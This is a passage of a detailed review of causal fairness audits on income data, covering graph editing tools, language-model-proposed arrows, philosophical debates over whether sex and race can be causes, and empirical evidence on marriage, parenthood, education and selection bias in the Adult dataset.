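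The auditor can calculate this unfairness from a partly directed graph as long as no undirected edge runs between a variable that the intervention sets and one that it does not set. Otherwise, the method lists the possible directions of those edges and averages the unfairness across them.

Averaging across graphs is practical for training but can mislead in an audit. Averaging the −0.003 and 0.184 that Binkytė and colleagues found would give about 0.09, which is not the result under either graph. It would also give half the weight to the graph with the impossible arrow from sex to age. It is better to rule out any graphs that background knowledge contradicts, then report the range across the rest. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* also keeps many graphs, learned from resampled data.

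### People who correct the graph

Ghai and Mueller (2022) present *D-BIAS*, a tool that shows a learned graph on screen and lets a person edit it. They demonstrated it on a random sample of 3,000 Adult records. The PC algorithm left seven edges undirected and produced two arrows Ghai and Mueller thought were wrong, one from marital status to gender and one from capital gain to education. They reversed both, reasoning for gender that a later event such as marriage can't affect an attribute people have from birth. Time tiers would have prevented the error in the gender arrow automatically.

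The tool shows whether each edit improves the graph's fit to the data, but a better fit is weak evidence that an arrow points the right way. The fitted model leaves out an edge until the user gives it a direction. The fit may therefore improve only because the two variables are associated, which the PC algorithm had already detected.

The corrected graph had four paths from gender to income, all indirect. Ghai and Mueller then deleted the arrows from gender to marital status, type of employer and hours, and generated new data from the edited graph. They made these deletions to remove bias, not to correct errors in the graph. The gap between the shares of men and women with high incomes fell from 19 to 6 percentage points. A logistic regression trained on the new data predicted the original incomes with 75 percent accuracy, down from 82 percent. Predicting a low income for everyone in the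 sample would have been about as accurate, although it would have identified no high earners.

Ten people, mostly computer science students, tried D-BIAS and an automated alternative. They rated D-BIAS higher for trust, accountability and ease of interpretation, but found it harder to use. The study did not test whether participants drew better graphs than PC, which matters more for an audit. Two participants worried that a biased user could misuse the tool. Ghai and Mueller show that this is possible by strengthening two arrows, which widens the income gap to 37 points. They recommend choosing users carefully and checking the tool's log of edits. Cohausz and colleagues' proposal to include stakeholders would also help, because the graph would no longer depend on one person's judgment.

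### Language models that propose arrows

A language model can supply background knowledge without an expert, because it was trained on text about subjects such as education and pay. Zanna and Sano propose a method that queries a language model about whether one variable affects another, and adds an arrow if the answer is yes and the arrow wouldn't create a loop. To choose the next pair of variables, the method combines three scores: how strongly the variables are associated in the data, how confident the language model was in earlier answers, and how rarely the method has already queried the pair.

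They tested it on their artificial version of Adult, whose graph has 28 arrows. To make the task realistic, they added random errors to the data, such as changing 5 percent of the entries in each categorical variable. Precision is the share of proposed arrows that are correct, recall is the share of true arrows the method finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Arrows proposed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Direct arrows to income from sex, race or age |
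|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 33 | 0.352 | 0.420 | 0.382 | None |
| GES | 44 | 0.368 | 0.580 | 0.473 | None |
| Language model asked about every pair | 69 | 0.331 | 0.813 | 0.470 | Sex, race, age |
| Language model asked about one variable at a time | 64 | 0.332 | 0.750 | 0.456 | Sex, race, age |
| Zanna and Sano's method | 17 | 0.792 | 0.464 | 0.585 | Sex, race |

The true graph has direct arrows to income from sex and race but not from age, so only Zanna and Sano's method got all three right. It also produced far fewer false arrows than the other methods. But it missed more than half of the true arrows, so an audit based on its graph could overlook many indirect paths.

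The test probably favors language models. Zanna and Sano based their graph partly on earlier fairness research, including Nabi and Shpitser's paper, and a language model may have learned from the same literature. Its agreement with the graph may therefore come from researchers' usual assumptions rather than from information about how incomes arise. Zanna and Sano also warn that the model's answers may reflect social stereotypes.

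They also tried many settings and reported the best-performing configuration from each run, which they could identify because they knew the true graph. An auditor working with the real Adult data would not know the true graph and so could not choose settings this way.

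## The view that sex and race cannot be treated as separate causes

The audits described so far treat sex or race as a cause of other variables, whether an expert draws the graph or an algorithm learns it. Some statisticians, philosophers and legal scholars reject this assumption. One objection is that nobody could change a person's sex or race in the way a causal claim requires. Another is that sex and race partly consist of the things that a graph shows as their effects.

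### Only a possible treatment can be a cause

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines an effect by comparing what would happen to the same person under two treatments. If t is a treatment, c is the alternative and Y is the outcome, the effect on person u is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Only one of these outcomes occurs for each person, so researchers estimate averages from different people. But both must be possible for each person. Holland therefore counts something as a cause only if it could, in principle, be a treatment in an experiment, even an unethical or impractical one.

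Holland compares three explanations of why a woman did well on an exam:

- **Her teacher coached her.** This can be a cause, because the teacher could have left her without coaching.
- **She studied.** This case is unclear because studying is voluntary. An experimenter could stop her from studying, but that is not the same as her choosing not to.
- **She is a woman.** This cannot be a cause. It is an attribute, and a person with a different attribute would no longer be the same unit. The sentence can only mean that women did better than men on the exam.

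Holland concludes that an arrow from an attribute to an outcome is "meaningless." He and the statistician Donald Rubin summed up the rule as "no causation without manipulation."

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) describes a related problem of timing in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, disguises himself as a white man. To imagine that Murphy had really been white at 23, we would also have to imagine a different upbringing, education and way of speaking. An analyst who holds these fixed leaves out part of the effect of race, but letting them change means comparing people who differ in more than race.

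Holland's rule excludes every arrow that starts at sex or race, including sex → income, sex → education and sex → marital status. The arrow from education to income can stay, because Holland accepts that the schooling a student receives can be a cause. Arrows from marital status and working hours are doubtful to the extent that people choose their marital status and hours.

The auditor can still do the same arithmetic, but the results mean something different. In the census pay example, the direct effect of $10,891 would be the average pay difference between men and women with the same recorded backgrounds and mediators. It would not show what any man would earn if he were a woman.

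The rule does allow the entry for sex to be a cause of predicted income, because an auditor can change only that entry and run the model again. The unit in this experiment is the record, so nobody has to change a person's sex.

### Sex and race may consist partly of their supposed effects

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the debate about manipulation misses the main problem, which is that race can't be separated from slavery, segregation and the other social practices that created racial categories and gave them their meaning. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to trying to measure the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay on some national outcome while holding history, language and institutions fixed. Once these are set aside, nothing recognizable as Germany or Uruguay remains to compare.

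Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply this argument to causal graphs. They distinguish causes from constitutive features, which make something what it is. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule rather than cause it. The relationship column in the Adult dataset contains an uncontroversial example of a constitutive relation. "Wife" means a married woman, so being a married woman does not cause someone to be a wife.

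Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is religion. A Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic, but if the Church abolished Mass and the papacy, Catholicism itself would be different. They argue similarly about sex, using the example that math is "a male-y thing." More men than women apply to math departments, and people associate the subject with men. A woman who studies math is still a woman, but if women and men studied it equally often, being a woman would have a somewhat different social meaning.

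They also argue that these patterns explain why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes may be irrational and unkind, but does not add to a wider system of inequality, because earlobes do not affect how society distributes education, work and respect. A graph that separates sex from all such patterns represents sex as if it were like earlobe type, and leaves out what makes sex discrimination especially serious.

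An employer might pay less for a job because people see it as women's work. In an income graph, this influence runs along the path sex → occupation → income, which the auditor may have labeled fair. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, the employer is acting on part of what sex means. They therefore reject the usual reasons for separating direct from indirect effects when looking for discrimination.

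An auditor who responds by labeling the path through occupation unfair still needs to know what it means to switch race from one value to another. Path-specific methods still make that switch at the top of the graph and follow the consequences, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise the same problem for claims about individuals. They conclude that social categories may usually not be changeable in the way such claims require, and they propose rules for using counterfactuals more carefully. Their argument applies directly to counterfactual fairness. In the earlier hours example, the calculation keeps a woman's "noise" of 4 and adds 6 hours to the 40 she works, giving 46 as the hours she would have worked as a man. This assumes that the noise represents something about her unrelated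 to being a woman. If her habits and plans developed partly through being treated as a woman, it is unclear what the calculation has kept the same.

### What the objections do to an audit

Calculations on a causal graph assume modularity, which means that an intervention on one variable leaves the equations for the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex violates this assumption.

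In the earlier model of hours and income, the observed gap is α + λβ, where α is the direct effect of sex on income, λ is the effect of sex on hours and β is the effect of hours on income. If α = 0.1, λ = 0.25 and β = 0.4, the gap is 20 points, half of it direct and half through hours. If modularity holds, equalizing men's and women's hours would leave a gap of 10 points.

Now suppose that employers pay women less only because they expect women in general to work short hours, so that α = 0.4λ. The current data would look the same. But once men and women worked the same hours and employers' expectations adjusted, both λ and α would be zero and the whole gap would disappear. Changing one woman's hours would not remove the whole gap, because the expectation is about women as a group.

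The two objections have different consequences for the quantities in an income audit:

| Quantity | If only possible treatments are causes | If sex partly consists of its supposed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap and demographic parity | Keep their meaning | Keep their meaning |
| Total effect of sex on income | Undefined | Unclear, since unequal pay may be part of what sex means |
| Direct, indirect and path-specific effects of sex | Undefined | No clear boundary between sex and the mediators |
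| Counterfactual fairness | Undefined | Unclear what "the same person, other sex" means |
| Effect of schooling on income | Keeps its meaning | Clear for one person, but may change if a whole group's schooling changes |
| Effect of the entry for sex on predicted income | Keeps its meaning | Keeps its meaning, but covers only part of how sex matters |

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose drawing constitutive diagrams, which would show the practices and beliefs that make up a category. People could then argue about which ways of acting on those features are wrong. This would make some hidden assumptions explicit, but it does not yet give an auditor anything to calculate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also leave open how to decide which features are constitutive, which an auditor would have to settle before using such a diagram.

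### Changing what a decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, try to answer the manipulation objection by defining the treatment as a decision-maker's perception of a person's race or sex, rather than the race or sex itself. The unit becomes the decision-maker, such as an employer. Researchers can manipulate the employer's perception, for example by changing the name on a résumé.

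The approach also specifies when the treatment occurs. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, suggests the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the attribute. An analyst can hold facts from before that moment fixed, but should not hold later ones fixed if the perception may have affected them.

Kohler-Hausmann's example of a North Carolina court case shows how much the timing matters. The US government accused a sheriff's office of discriminating against Latino drivers, and its expert analyzed 20,059 traffic stop forms. The judge objected that the analysis did not account for factors such as how drivers behaved toward the deputies. But a deputy who perceives a driver as Latino may treat that driver worse from the start, which could affect the driver's behavior. Holding behavior fixed would then hide part of the effect of that perception.

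For income, the arrow sex → income becomes perceived sex → pay. An auditor can hold education fixed if the applicant finished it before meeting the employer. Holding occupation and hours fixed is harder to justify, because the employer may have assigned them after perceiving the applicant's sex. The census pay example holds both fixed, so its $10,891 figure does not isolate how employers respond to perceived sex. A better estimate would need the employer's identity and the date of the decision, and neither the Adult dataset nor ACSIncome includes either.

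This reply works only for the direct effect. In a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events." If schools treated girls differently, the consequences are already part of each applicant's record when the employer sees it. A separate study could examine how teachers respond to perceived sex, but it would measure only the effect of those teachers' decisions, and the arrow from sex to education is supposed to cover more than that.

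Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, challenge even the direct effect. They argue that when people perceive someone's race, they notice skin color or ancestry and also call to mind beliefs about such things as the person's neighborhood, wealth and risk of arrest. These beliefs affect how they interpret other facts. They cite a study by Kunda and Thagard (1996) in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when they thought a Black person had done it.

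Suppose a prosecutor reviews two people with no previous arrests, one Black and one white. If the prosecutor knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, the Black person's clean record may seem more impressive. The prosecutor may therefore draw different conclusions about the two people from the same record. Similarly, if a man and a woman both have a year out of work on their résumés, an employer might assume that he lost his job and that she was caring for a child.

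Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers who test for discrimination to state what they think perceiving race involves and which people they think deserve equal treatment. They do not conclude that the testing should stop. Their demand is reasonable because a résumé experiment can show that changing a name changes employers' responses, but calling the difference discrimination also requires a view about how employers should respond.

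### Varying one part of race or sex

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is a social construction but argue that researchers can separate it into elements, such as names, dialects and neighborhoods. These elements can change, so a researcher can vary one and measure the effect.

In an income graph, several nodes would replace the single node for race, and one path might run neighborhood → education → income. The node for sex could be replaced in the same way, with a path such as child care duties → work hours → income. A program that provides free child care could change child care duties, so they would count as a cause even under Holland's rule.

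This reply lets an auditor estimate more than the direct effect, because it covers paths through education, marriage or hours that begin with something people can change. It does not restore the arrow from race to neighborhood, since it treats neighborhood as an element of race. It also does not give a total effect of race, because the auditor could add up the effects of the elements only if changing one left the effects of the others unchanged, which Kohler-Hausmann disputes. For example, a Black family that moves to a mostly white neighborhood may not get the same benefits from living there as its white neighbors. An auditor who uses this approach should therefore report an effect of neighborhood or child care, not of race or sex.

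### Equalizing other conditions

VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables*, agree that no reasonable intervention changes race itself and suggest intervening on other conditions instead. As Kohler-Hausmann quotes them, a researcher studying health could estimate the inequality that would remain if Black people had the same distribution of family and neighborhood circumstances as white people.

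The earlier invented population, with its gap of 14 points, shows how this works for income. There, 40 percent of married women and 10 percent of unmarried women have a high income. If women's marriage rate rose from 30 percent to the men's 60 percent, the share of all women with a high income would rise from 19 percent to

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 percent.

The men's figure is 33 percent, so the gap would fall by 9 points, from 14 to 5. The earlier analysis called those 9 points the indirect effect of sex and the remaining 5 the direct effect. But this calculation changes marital status, not sex. It gives the same answer whether sex affects marital status or the two are associated for another reason, so it avoids the earlier dispute over whether the total effect is 14 points or 5.

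The auditor still has to know how marriage affects income. If married women earn more only because they are older, raising the marriage rate would leave women at 19 percent and the gap at 14 points. The reply therefore preserves a causal interpretation of the second half of a path such as sex → marital status → income, and does the same for education. It treats the first half as an association and the direct effect as the gap that remains.

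Kohler-Hausmann asks why the relationship between race and health would stay the same in a society where Black and white people had equal circumstances. The same doubt applies to income in the example with α = 0.4λ. For ordinary economic reasons, a degree might also add less to pay if many more people had one. Estimates of this kind are more reliable for a small program than for a change across a whole society.

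### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Other philosophers and social scientists reject Holland's rule itself. The economist James Heckman, whom Kohler-Hausmann cites, argues that Holland confuses defining an effect with being able to measure it. Marcellesi's *Is Race a Cause?* (2013) also disputes the argument that race cannot be a cause.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, Weinberger (2022) considers three responses to the problem inadequate: replacing race with perceived race, dividing it into components, and giving up causal methods. Weinberger focuses on signals of race, such as names. An experiment that changes the names on résumés does not change anyone's race, but it can still reveal racial discrimination if race affects outcomes in ordinary hiring through such signals.

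If race and sex can be causes without being manipulable, the auditor can restore all the arrows that Holland's rule removed, including those to education and marriage. The auditor still needs a clear account of what would be different if someone's sex or race were different. This is easier for sex, because chance largely determines whether a child inherits the chromosomes of a girl or a boy. We can therefore compare the average incomes of people conceived as girls and people conceived as boys. This comparison is between groups, so it doesn't require the same person to exist as both. It would include every later effect on education, marriage and work. Race isn't assigned by chance in this way, because a child's ancestry depends on who the parents are.

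This defense is convincing for the average total effect of being born female in a particular society. It does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whose objection would remain even if changing a person's sex were easy. They would say that the comparison measures the effect of a biological trait and doesn't show how to separate the social category of sex from education or occupation.

### Where the two sides still disagree

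The remaining dispute is mainly about whether patterns such as women's shorter working hours are effects of sex or part of it. Defenders of causal graphs can answer by dating each variable. A person's sex at birth comes before their occupation at 30, so the occupation cannot be part of it. They can also add a node for employers' expectations, with last year's difference between men's and women's hours as a cause. The equation α = 0.4λ would then describe an ordinary causal process, although the graph would need variables for whole groups as well as for individuals.

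Dates make the predictions clearer, but critics can accept the dates and still object. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the relevant factor is a woman's social position when the employer makes a decision, which includes existing beliefs about women's work.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) proposes a compromise that treats race as a high-level summary of more detailed features. Whoever draws the graph has to state which features make up race, and others can challenge the choice. In an income graph, the auditor would have to decide whether doing most of the child care is part of being a woman or an effect of it. If it is part of being a woman, its influence on pay counts toward the effect of sex itself rather than the indirect effect.

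The two sides also disagree about what equal treatment means. Another essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Judea Pearl supports the causal definition of discrimination by citing a court ruling, in which the question is whether the employer would have made the same decision about an otherwise identical worker of another race. Plečko and Bareinboim apply a similar test by comparing people with the same values of the listed variables. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that matching people on any list of variables cannot make them the same in every respect except race or sex. The auditor therefore has to give a moral reason why people who match on the chosen variables should receive equal pay.

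## What the evidence says about marital status, education, occupation and hours

An auditor who accepts sex and race as causes still has to decide which arrows to draw. The Adult dataset is poor evidence for this, because it records whether people are married and well paid but not which came first. Economists and sociologists have better evidence on several of the disputed arrows, from experiments and from surveys that follow the same people for decades.

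### Does marriage raise men's pay?

*Is There a Male Marital Wage Premium?* (Ludwig and Brüderl, 2018) reviews a long debate about why married men earn more. In US data from the 1970s to the 1990s, married men earned 25 to 30 percent more per hour than unmarried men. Marriage may raise men's wages, for example because wives take over housework or employers favor breadwinners. Alternatively, men with good prospects may be more likely to marry. Only the first explanation supports an arrow from marital status to income.

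Researchers can compare each man with himself before and after his wedding, using the model

log wage = a + b × experience + β × married,

where a is a separate constant for each man and β is the effect of marriage. This shrinks the difference a good deal. Dougherty (2006) found a premium of 16 percent when comparing different men and 6 percent with a separate constant for each man. Ahituv and Lerman (2007) found 17.5 and 8 percent.

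The model still overestimates the effect of marriage if the pay of men who marry was already growing faster. Suppose one man's pay grows by 5 percent a year while other men's grows by 3 percent, and he marries halfway through a ten-year record. The model applies the 3 percent rate to him too, so its estimate of the effect of marriage includes the extra 2 percent a year, which adds up to about 10 percent between the two halves of the record. Ludwig and Brüderl therefore gave each man his own growth rate b as well as his own constant. They applied both models to a national survey that followed young Americans from 1979 to 2012. They found a marriage premium with the first model, as in earlier work, but no effect of marriage with the second.

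Killewald and Lundberg reached a similar conclusion from the same survey in *New Evidence Against a Causal Marriage Wage Premium* (2017), which they summarize in the population research magazine N-IUSSP. Men's pay starts to rise unusually fast before they marry, and some researchers think this is because men work harder when they expect to marry soon. But pay rose at least as much before "shotgun marriages" (those followed by a birth within seven months), even though fewer of these men would have expected to marry soon. Men who married at 27 or older had no unusual pay growth. Killewald and Lundberg suggest that many men settle into steady work and marry at about the same age, without either causing the other.

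The evidence is mixed. Killewald and Lundberg also argue that some of the premium fades before a divorce. *Does Marriage Help Men Become Better Earners?*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage, counters that a man in a failing marriage may already have stopped trying to be a good provider.

McConnell and Valladares-Esteban (2021) pose a more serious challenge in *On the Marriage Wage Premium*. They used about 1.5 million records from 1977 to 2018 from the same survey as Adult. To isolate the effect of marriage on pay, they used the marriage rate among people 6 to 15 years older of the same sex, in the same state, with similar education and the same parental status. A higher rate was meant to make people more likely to marry but have no other connection to their pay. By this method, marriage raised men's pay throughout the period. It lowered women's pay until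 the 1980s and raised it from the mid-2000s.

McConnell and Valladares-Esteban's method depends on the assumption that places where more people marry do not also treat men's careers differently. They accept that traditional views about gender could raise men's pay directly, which would make their estimate for men too high, but they found that the pattern survived fairly large violations of the assumption. Ludwig and Brüderl have to assume that a man's pay would have kept growing at his own rate had he stayed single. Their assumption seems easier to believe, so the evidence leans against a large effect of marriage on men's pay but does not rule out a modest one.

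The result for women may matter more in an audit of Adult, because an audit with men as the baseline calculates the indirect effect through marital status from the incomes of married and unmarried women. Adult dates from 1994, between the period when McConnell and Valladares-Esteban found a penalty for wives and the period when they found a premium. Even the study most favorable to an arrow from marital status to income therefore gives little reason to expect a large effect on women's pay in Adult.

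Pay also affects marriage. *State minimum wage increases delay marriage and reduce divorce among low‐wage households* reports that raising a state's minimum wage by $1 an hour lowered marriage rates among people aged 18 to 35 by about two percentage points. A small survey in *Nonlabor Income and Age at Marriage* suggests the opposite effect for men in China who married before 1980, since 19 of the 44 men had delayed marriage because their income was low. Whether the effect is positive or negative seems to depend on the setting, but both results are reasons to consider an arrow from income to marital status.

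### Parenthood and working hours

The evidence is stronger for children than for marriage. In *Children and Gender Inequality* (2019), Kleven, Landais and Søgaard used Danish administrative records from 1980 to 2013 to follow parents' earnings before and after their first child. Men's and women's earnings moved in parallel until the birth. Mothers' earnings then fell sharply, while fathers' hardly changed. The study measures the difference as

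child penalty = (change for men − change for women) ÷ women's expected earnings without children,

where each change is relative to the year before the birth and adjusted for age and calendar year. In the long run the penalty was about 20 percent. Roughly equal parts came from mothers leaving work, working fewer hours and earning less per hour. *Child Penalties across Countries* (2019), by Kleven and four colleagues, puts the long-run penalty at 31 percent in the United States and 61 percent in Germany. Kleven, Landais and Søgaard also found similar long-run penalties for adoptive and biological mothers in *Does Biology Drive Child Penalties?* (2021), so pregnancy and birth are unlikely to be the main cause.

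The long-run figures are open to the same doubt as the marriage premium, because people choose when to have children. In *Is There Really a Child Penalty in the Long Run?* (2024), Lundborg, Plug and Rasmussen compared women whose first fertility treatment succeeded with women whose first failed. They found a large loss of earnings soon after birth that later disappeared. They argue that many women have a first child when their earnings are about to level off anyway, which would make the penalty look more lasting than it is. Both methods support a large effect in the first years.

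To represent these results, a causal graph needs arrows into hours from both sex and parenthood, with an equation for hours in which parenthood has a larger effect on women. The path sex → parenthood → hours does not represent them, because men and women become parents at similar rates, so sex has little effect on parenthood.

Adult has no column for children, so parenthood is an unrecorded common cause of hours, occupation and income. Even a correct graph of the recorded columns would leave the direct and indirect effects of sex unidentifiable. Parenthood also bears on whether hours should be labelled fair. In an analysis of Adult, the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation treats hours as a legitimate reason for different predictions, but adds that women's hours may reflect social pressure to stay home and raise children. The Danish results show that much of the difference in hours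 between men and women begins with the first child, but they cannot separate pressure from preference.

### Education

Sex had only a small effect on education among the adults in the 1990s data. In McConnell and Valladares-Esteban's sample of white people aged 25 to 54, 32 percent of men and 29 percent of women had a college degree in 1991–97. By 2012–18, the figures were 40 percent of men and 46 percent of women. An auditor can draw the same arrow from sex to education in both periods, but the path through education to income would slightly favor men in the first period and favor women in the second. Auditors therefore should not apply an effect size estimated on Adult to newer data.

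The arrow from education to income has good support. Zimmerman (2014), in *The Returns to College Admission for Academically Marginal Students*, compared Florida applicants with grades just above and just below a state university's admission cutoff, two groups that should be nearly alike in ability and background. Admission raised earnings 8 to 14 years after high school by 22 percent. The effect may differ for students further from the cutoff.

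### How employers respond to names

Résumé experiments measure the effect of perceived race and sex. In the largest U.S. experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications with randomly assigned names to 108 large companies. The companies contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than applicants with distinctively white names. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of this difference.

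There was no clear average difference between male and female names. But the gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some favored men and others women.

The experiment supports an arrow from perceived race to being contacted by an employer, which is several steps away from a salary. The applications were also for entry-level jobs, so the results are weak evidence about how employers set pay or choose whom to promote. Discrimination at this stage may still lower income by keeping people out of better jobs or leaving them unemployed. An audit that holds occupation fixed would count exclusion from better jobs toward the indirect effect. A dataset that includes only people with working hours would not capture the effect of unemployment at all.

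### Why holding occupation fixed can mislead

Many audits compare men and women in the same occupation. This can produce a false result if something unmeasured, such as ability, affects both occupation and pay. Occupation is then a collider on the path sex → occupation ← ability → pay, and holding it fixed opens that path.

In a hypothetical company of 100 men and 100 women, half of each group has high ability. Everyone earns a base of $30,000, managers earn another $30,000, and people with high ability earn another $20,000. Sex has no effect on pay within a job, but the company makes it much harder for women to become managers.

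| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 60, of whom 45 have high ability | 20, of whom 18 have high ability |
| Other staff | 40, of whom 5 have high ability | 80, of whom 32 have high ability |
| Average pay of managers | $75,000 | $78,000 |
| Average pay of other staff | $32,500 | $38,000 |
| Average pay overall | $58,000 | $46,000 |

Women earn more than men in both jobs. Because the company promotes so few women, the ones who become managers are nearly all of high ability, and many able women remain among the other staff. An auditor without data on ability would calculate, with men as the baseline:

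- direct effect = 0.6 × (75,000 − 78,000) + 0.4 × (32,500 − 38,000) = −$4,000
- indirect effect = (0.6 − 0.2) × (78,000 − 38,000) = $16,000

These add up to the $12,000 gap, but both are wrong. The true direct effect is zero and the true indirect effect is $12,000. The audit would make the company appear to favor women when it sets pay, although its only unequal treatment is against them. If the company also paid every man $4,000 more than a woman of equal ability in the same job, the measured direct effect would be zero, and the audit would miss the unequal pay.

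The error can also go the other way, as in the earlier example of unrecorded work experience.

Economists have faced this problem for decades in a method called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits a wage gap into an explained and an unexplained part:

- explained = (men's average characteristics − women's) × what those characteristics earn for women
- unexplained = men's average characteristics × (what they earn for men − what they earn for women)

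The method fits separate linear regressions for men and women, with a constant term among the characteristics. The unexplained part is a linear version of the direct effect in the standard fairness model, with men as the baseline. The explained part combines the indirect and spurious effects. In the earlier census pay example, the unexplained part would be $10,891 and the explained part $4,163.

*Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps* (Huber, 2015) shows that wage gap decompositions amount to a very simple causal model with mediators. Sex is settled at birth, while education, occupation and experience come later and may share causes with pay. The usual decomposition holds these later variables fixed as if they shared no causes with pay. More flexible regressions do not help, because they still omit the common causes. Huber proposes methods that adjust for those causes when they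 have been measured. Without these measurements, an auditor can still report the explained and unexplained parts of the gap, but only as a description of it.

### The missing wives in the Adult dataset

Several audits of the Adult dataset attribute much of the income gap between men and women to the path sex → marital status → income. Most of the association between sex and marital status in the dataset probably comes from how its creators selected the records.

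YData (2024) counted 13,193 husbands and only 1,568 wives in Adult's standard training file. Husbands make up 61 percent of the men, and wives 15 percent of the women. Every legal marriage in the United States in 1994 joined a man and a woman, so the population had about as many wives as husbands. The survey covers whole households, so it should have included nearly all of these husbands' wives.

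The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists four conditions for including a record: age above 16, a survey weight above 1, weekly hours above 0, and adjusted gross income above $100. The hours condition removed wives without paid work, but this explains only a small part of the shortage of wives. About 76 percent of the women in McConnell and Valladares-Esteban's sample had jobs in 1991–97.

The income condition is the more likely cause. Adjusted gross income comes from a tax return, and couples usually file one return together. The survey does not ask for this figure. According to IPUMS CPS, which distributes the survey's data, the Census Bureau estimates it with a model that simulates tax returns. *Methods and Assumptions of the CPS ASEC Tax Model* (Lin, 2022) describes the version used before 2004, which also treated married couples as joint filers.

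The Census Bureau explained in a 2008 reply, posted by the economist Daniel Feenberg, that only one spouse's record contains the tax amounts. The reply concerns later years of the survey, but the IPUMS CPS entry *UH_AGI_A1*, which covers the same variable for 1992 to 2010, also traces the value to the head of the tax filing unit. If the other spouse's record had no value, requiring a value above $100 would have removed that spouse, usually the wife, even if she had a well-paid job.

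This explanation is an inference from how the Census Bureau stored the figures, but a simple calculation supports it. The second column below assumes that the condition removed exactly one spouse from every couple, and adds those spouses back.

| | Training file | One spouse restored per couple |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 21,790 | 23,358 |
| Husbands | 13,193 (61%) | 14,761 (63%) |
| Women | 10,771 | 23,964 |
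| Wives | 1,568 (15%) | 14,761 (62%) |

Restoring the missing wives makes the numbers of men and women almost equal, as they should be in a national survey, and reduces the 46-point difference in marriage rates to less than 2 points. Some of these wives would not have had jobs. If 76 percent did and the dataset left out the rest, the difference would be about 7 points.

Inclusion in the Adult dataset is a collider (sex → included ← marital status). Any analysis of Adult conditions on inclusion, because the dataset contains only included people, so the path between sex and marital status is open even if neither affects the other.

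The effect on an audit can be large. With men as the baseline and no confounders,

indirect effect = difference in marriage rates × difference in high-income rates between married and unmarried women.

If the second difference is 30 points, as in the earlier invented population, Adult's marriage rates give an indirect effect of about 14 points. The restored rates give about 0.5 points, or 2 if wives without jobs are still excluded. The second difference may be distorted too, because the wives who remain in Adult are not a random sample of working wives. The 17.5 points that Zhang and colleagues found through marital status, and the similar results from learned graphs, may therefore come mostly from a filter on tax records.

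The same filter may also explain why women in Adult are more likely than men to be in their early twenties and to be Black. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) reports both differences, attributes them to sampling, and therefore keeps only white people, which leaves 26,052 records. A shortage of wives would produce both differences, since unmarried women are younger on average and Black women are more likely to be unmarried. Keeping only white people removes the link between sex and race but does not correct the shortage of wives.

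The standard fairness model can account for part of the problem. According to *Conditional Independence Tests*, a worked example for that model, the dashed arrow between sex and the background variables can represent selection bias. An auditor who uses Adult should therefore put marital status with the background variables, so that its association with sex counts as spurious. Neither this step nor the survey weight, which was designed for the full sample, corrects the distorted incomes of the remaining wives. The version of Adult that Ding and colleagues rebuilt has only about 700 more rows than the original, so it cannot contain the missing wives.

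ACSIncome is a better choice for studying marital status. Ding and colleagues applied similar filters to it but used each person's own income, so a wife does not drop out because of how the couple files its taxes. It still leaves out people without working hours, including many mothers who left their jobs. Changing the filters can also shift the results. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) compares two versions of the Californian data with the same income cutoff of about $36,000 but different filters. The share of women above the cutoff was 43.8 percent in one version and 29.4 percent in the other.

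### Which arrows have support, and which may run both ways

| Arrow | Support | Possible arrow in the other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Education → income | Strong | Income may pay for later study |
| Hours → income | Strong, since many jobs pay by the hour | Hourly pay may affect how long people choose to work |
| Parenthood → mothers' hours and income | Strong for the first years, disputed after that | Income may affect when people have children |
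| Perceived race → contact from employers | Strong, from a randomized experiment | None |
| Perceived sex → contact from employers | Good, but the direction varies between employers | None |
| Occupation → income | Likely, but its size is hard to separate from ability | Low pay may lead people to change occupation |
| Sex → education | Small in the 1990s, and since reversed | None |
| Marital status → income | Disputed for men, with no clear effect for women in the mid-1990s | Income affects marriage |
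| Sex → marital status | Weak, and mostly selection in Adult | None |

Marital status and income may each affect the other, and a graph without loops can show both effects if each variable has a date. For a group of men whose records run from 25 to 30, an auditor might draw:

- pay at 25 → married by 27 → pay at 30
- pay at 25 → pay at 30
- career prospects → pay at 25, married by 27 and pay at 30

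No arrow points backward in time, so the graph has no loops. Each disputed claim has its own arrow. Ludwig and Brüderl's result, for example, implies that the arrow from marriage by 27 to pay at 30 is close to zero once career prospects are held fixed. An auditor can treat hours, occupation and parenthood the same way, giving each a node for every period in which it might change.

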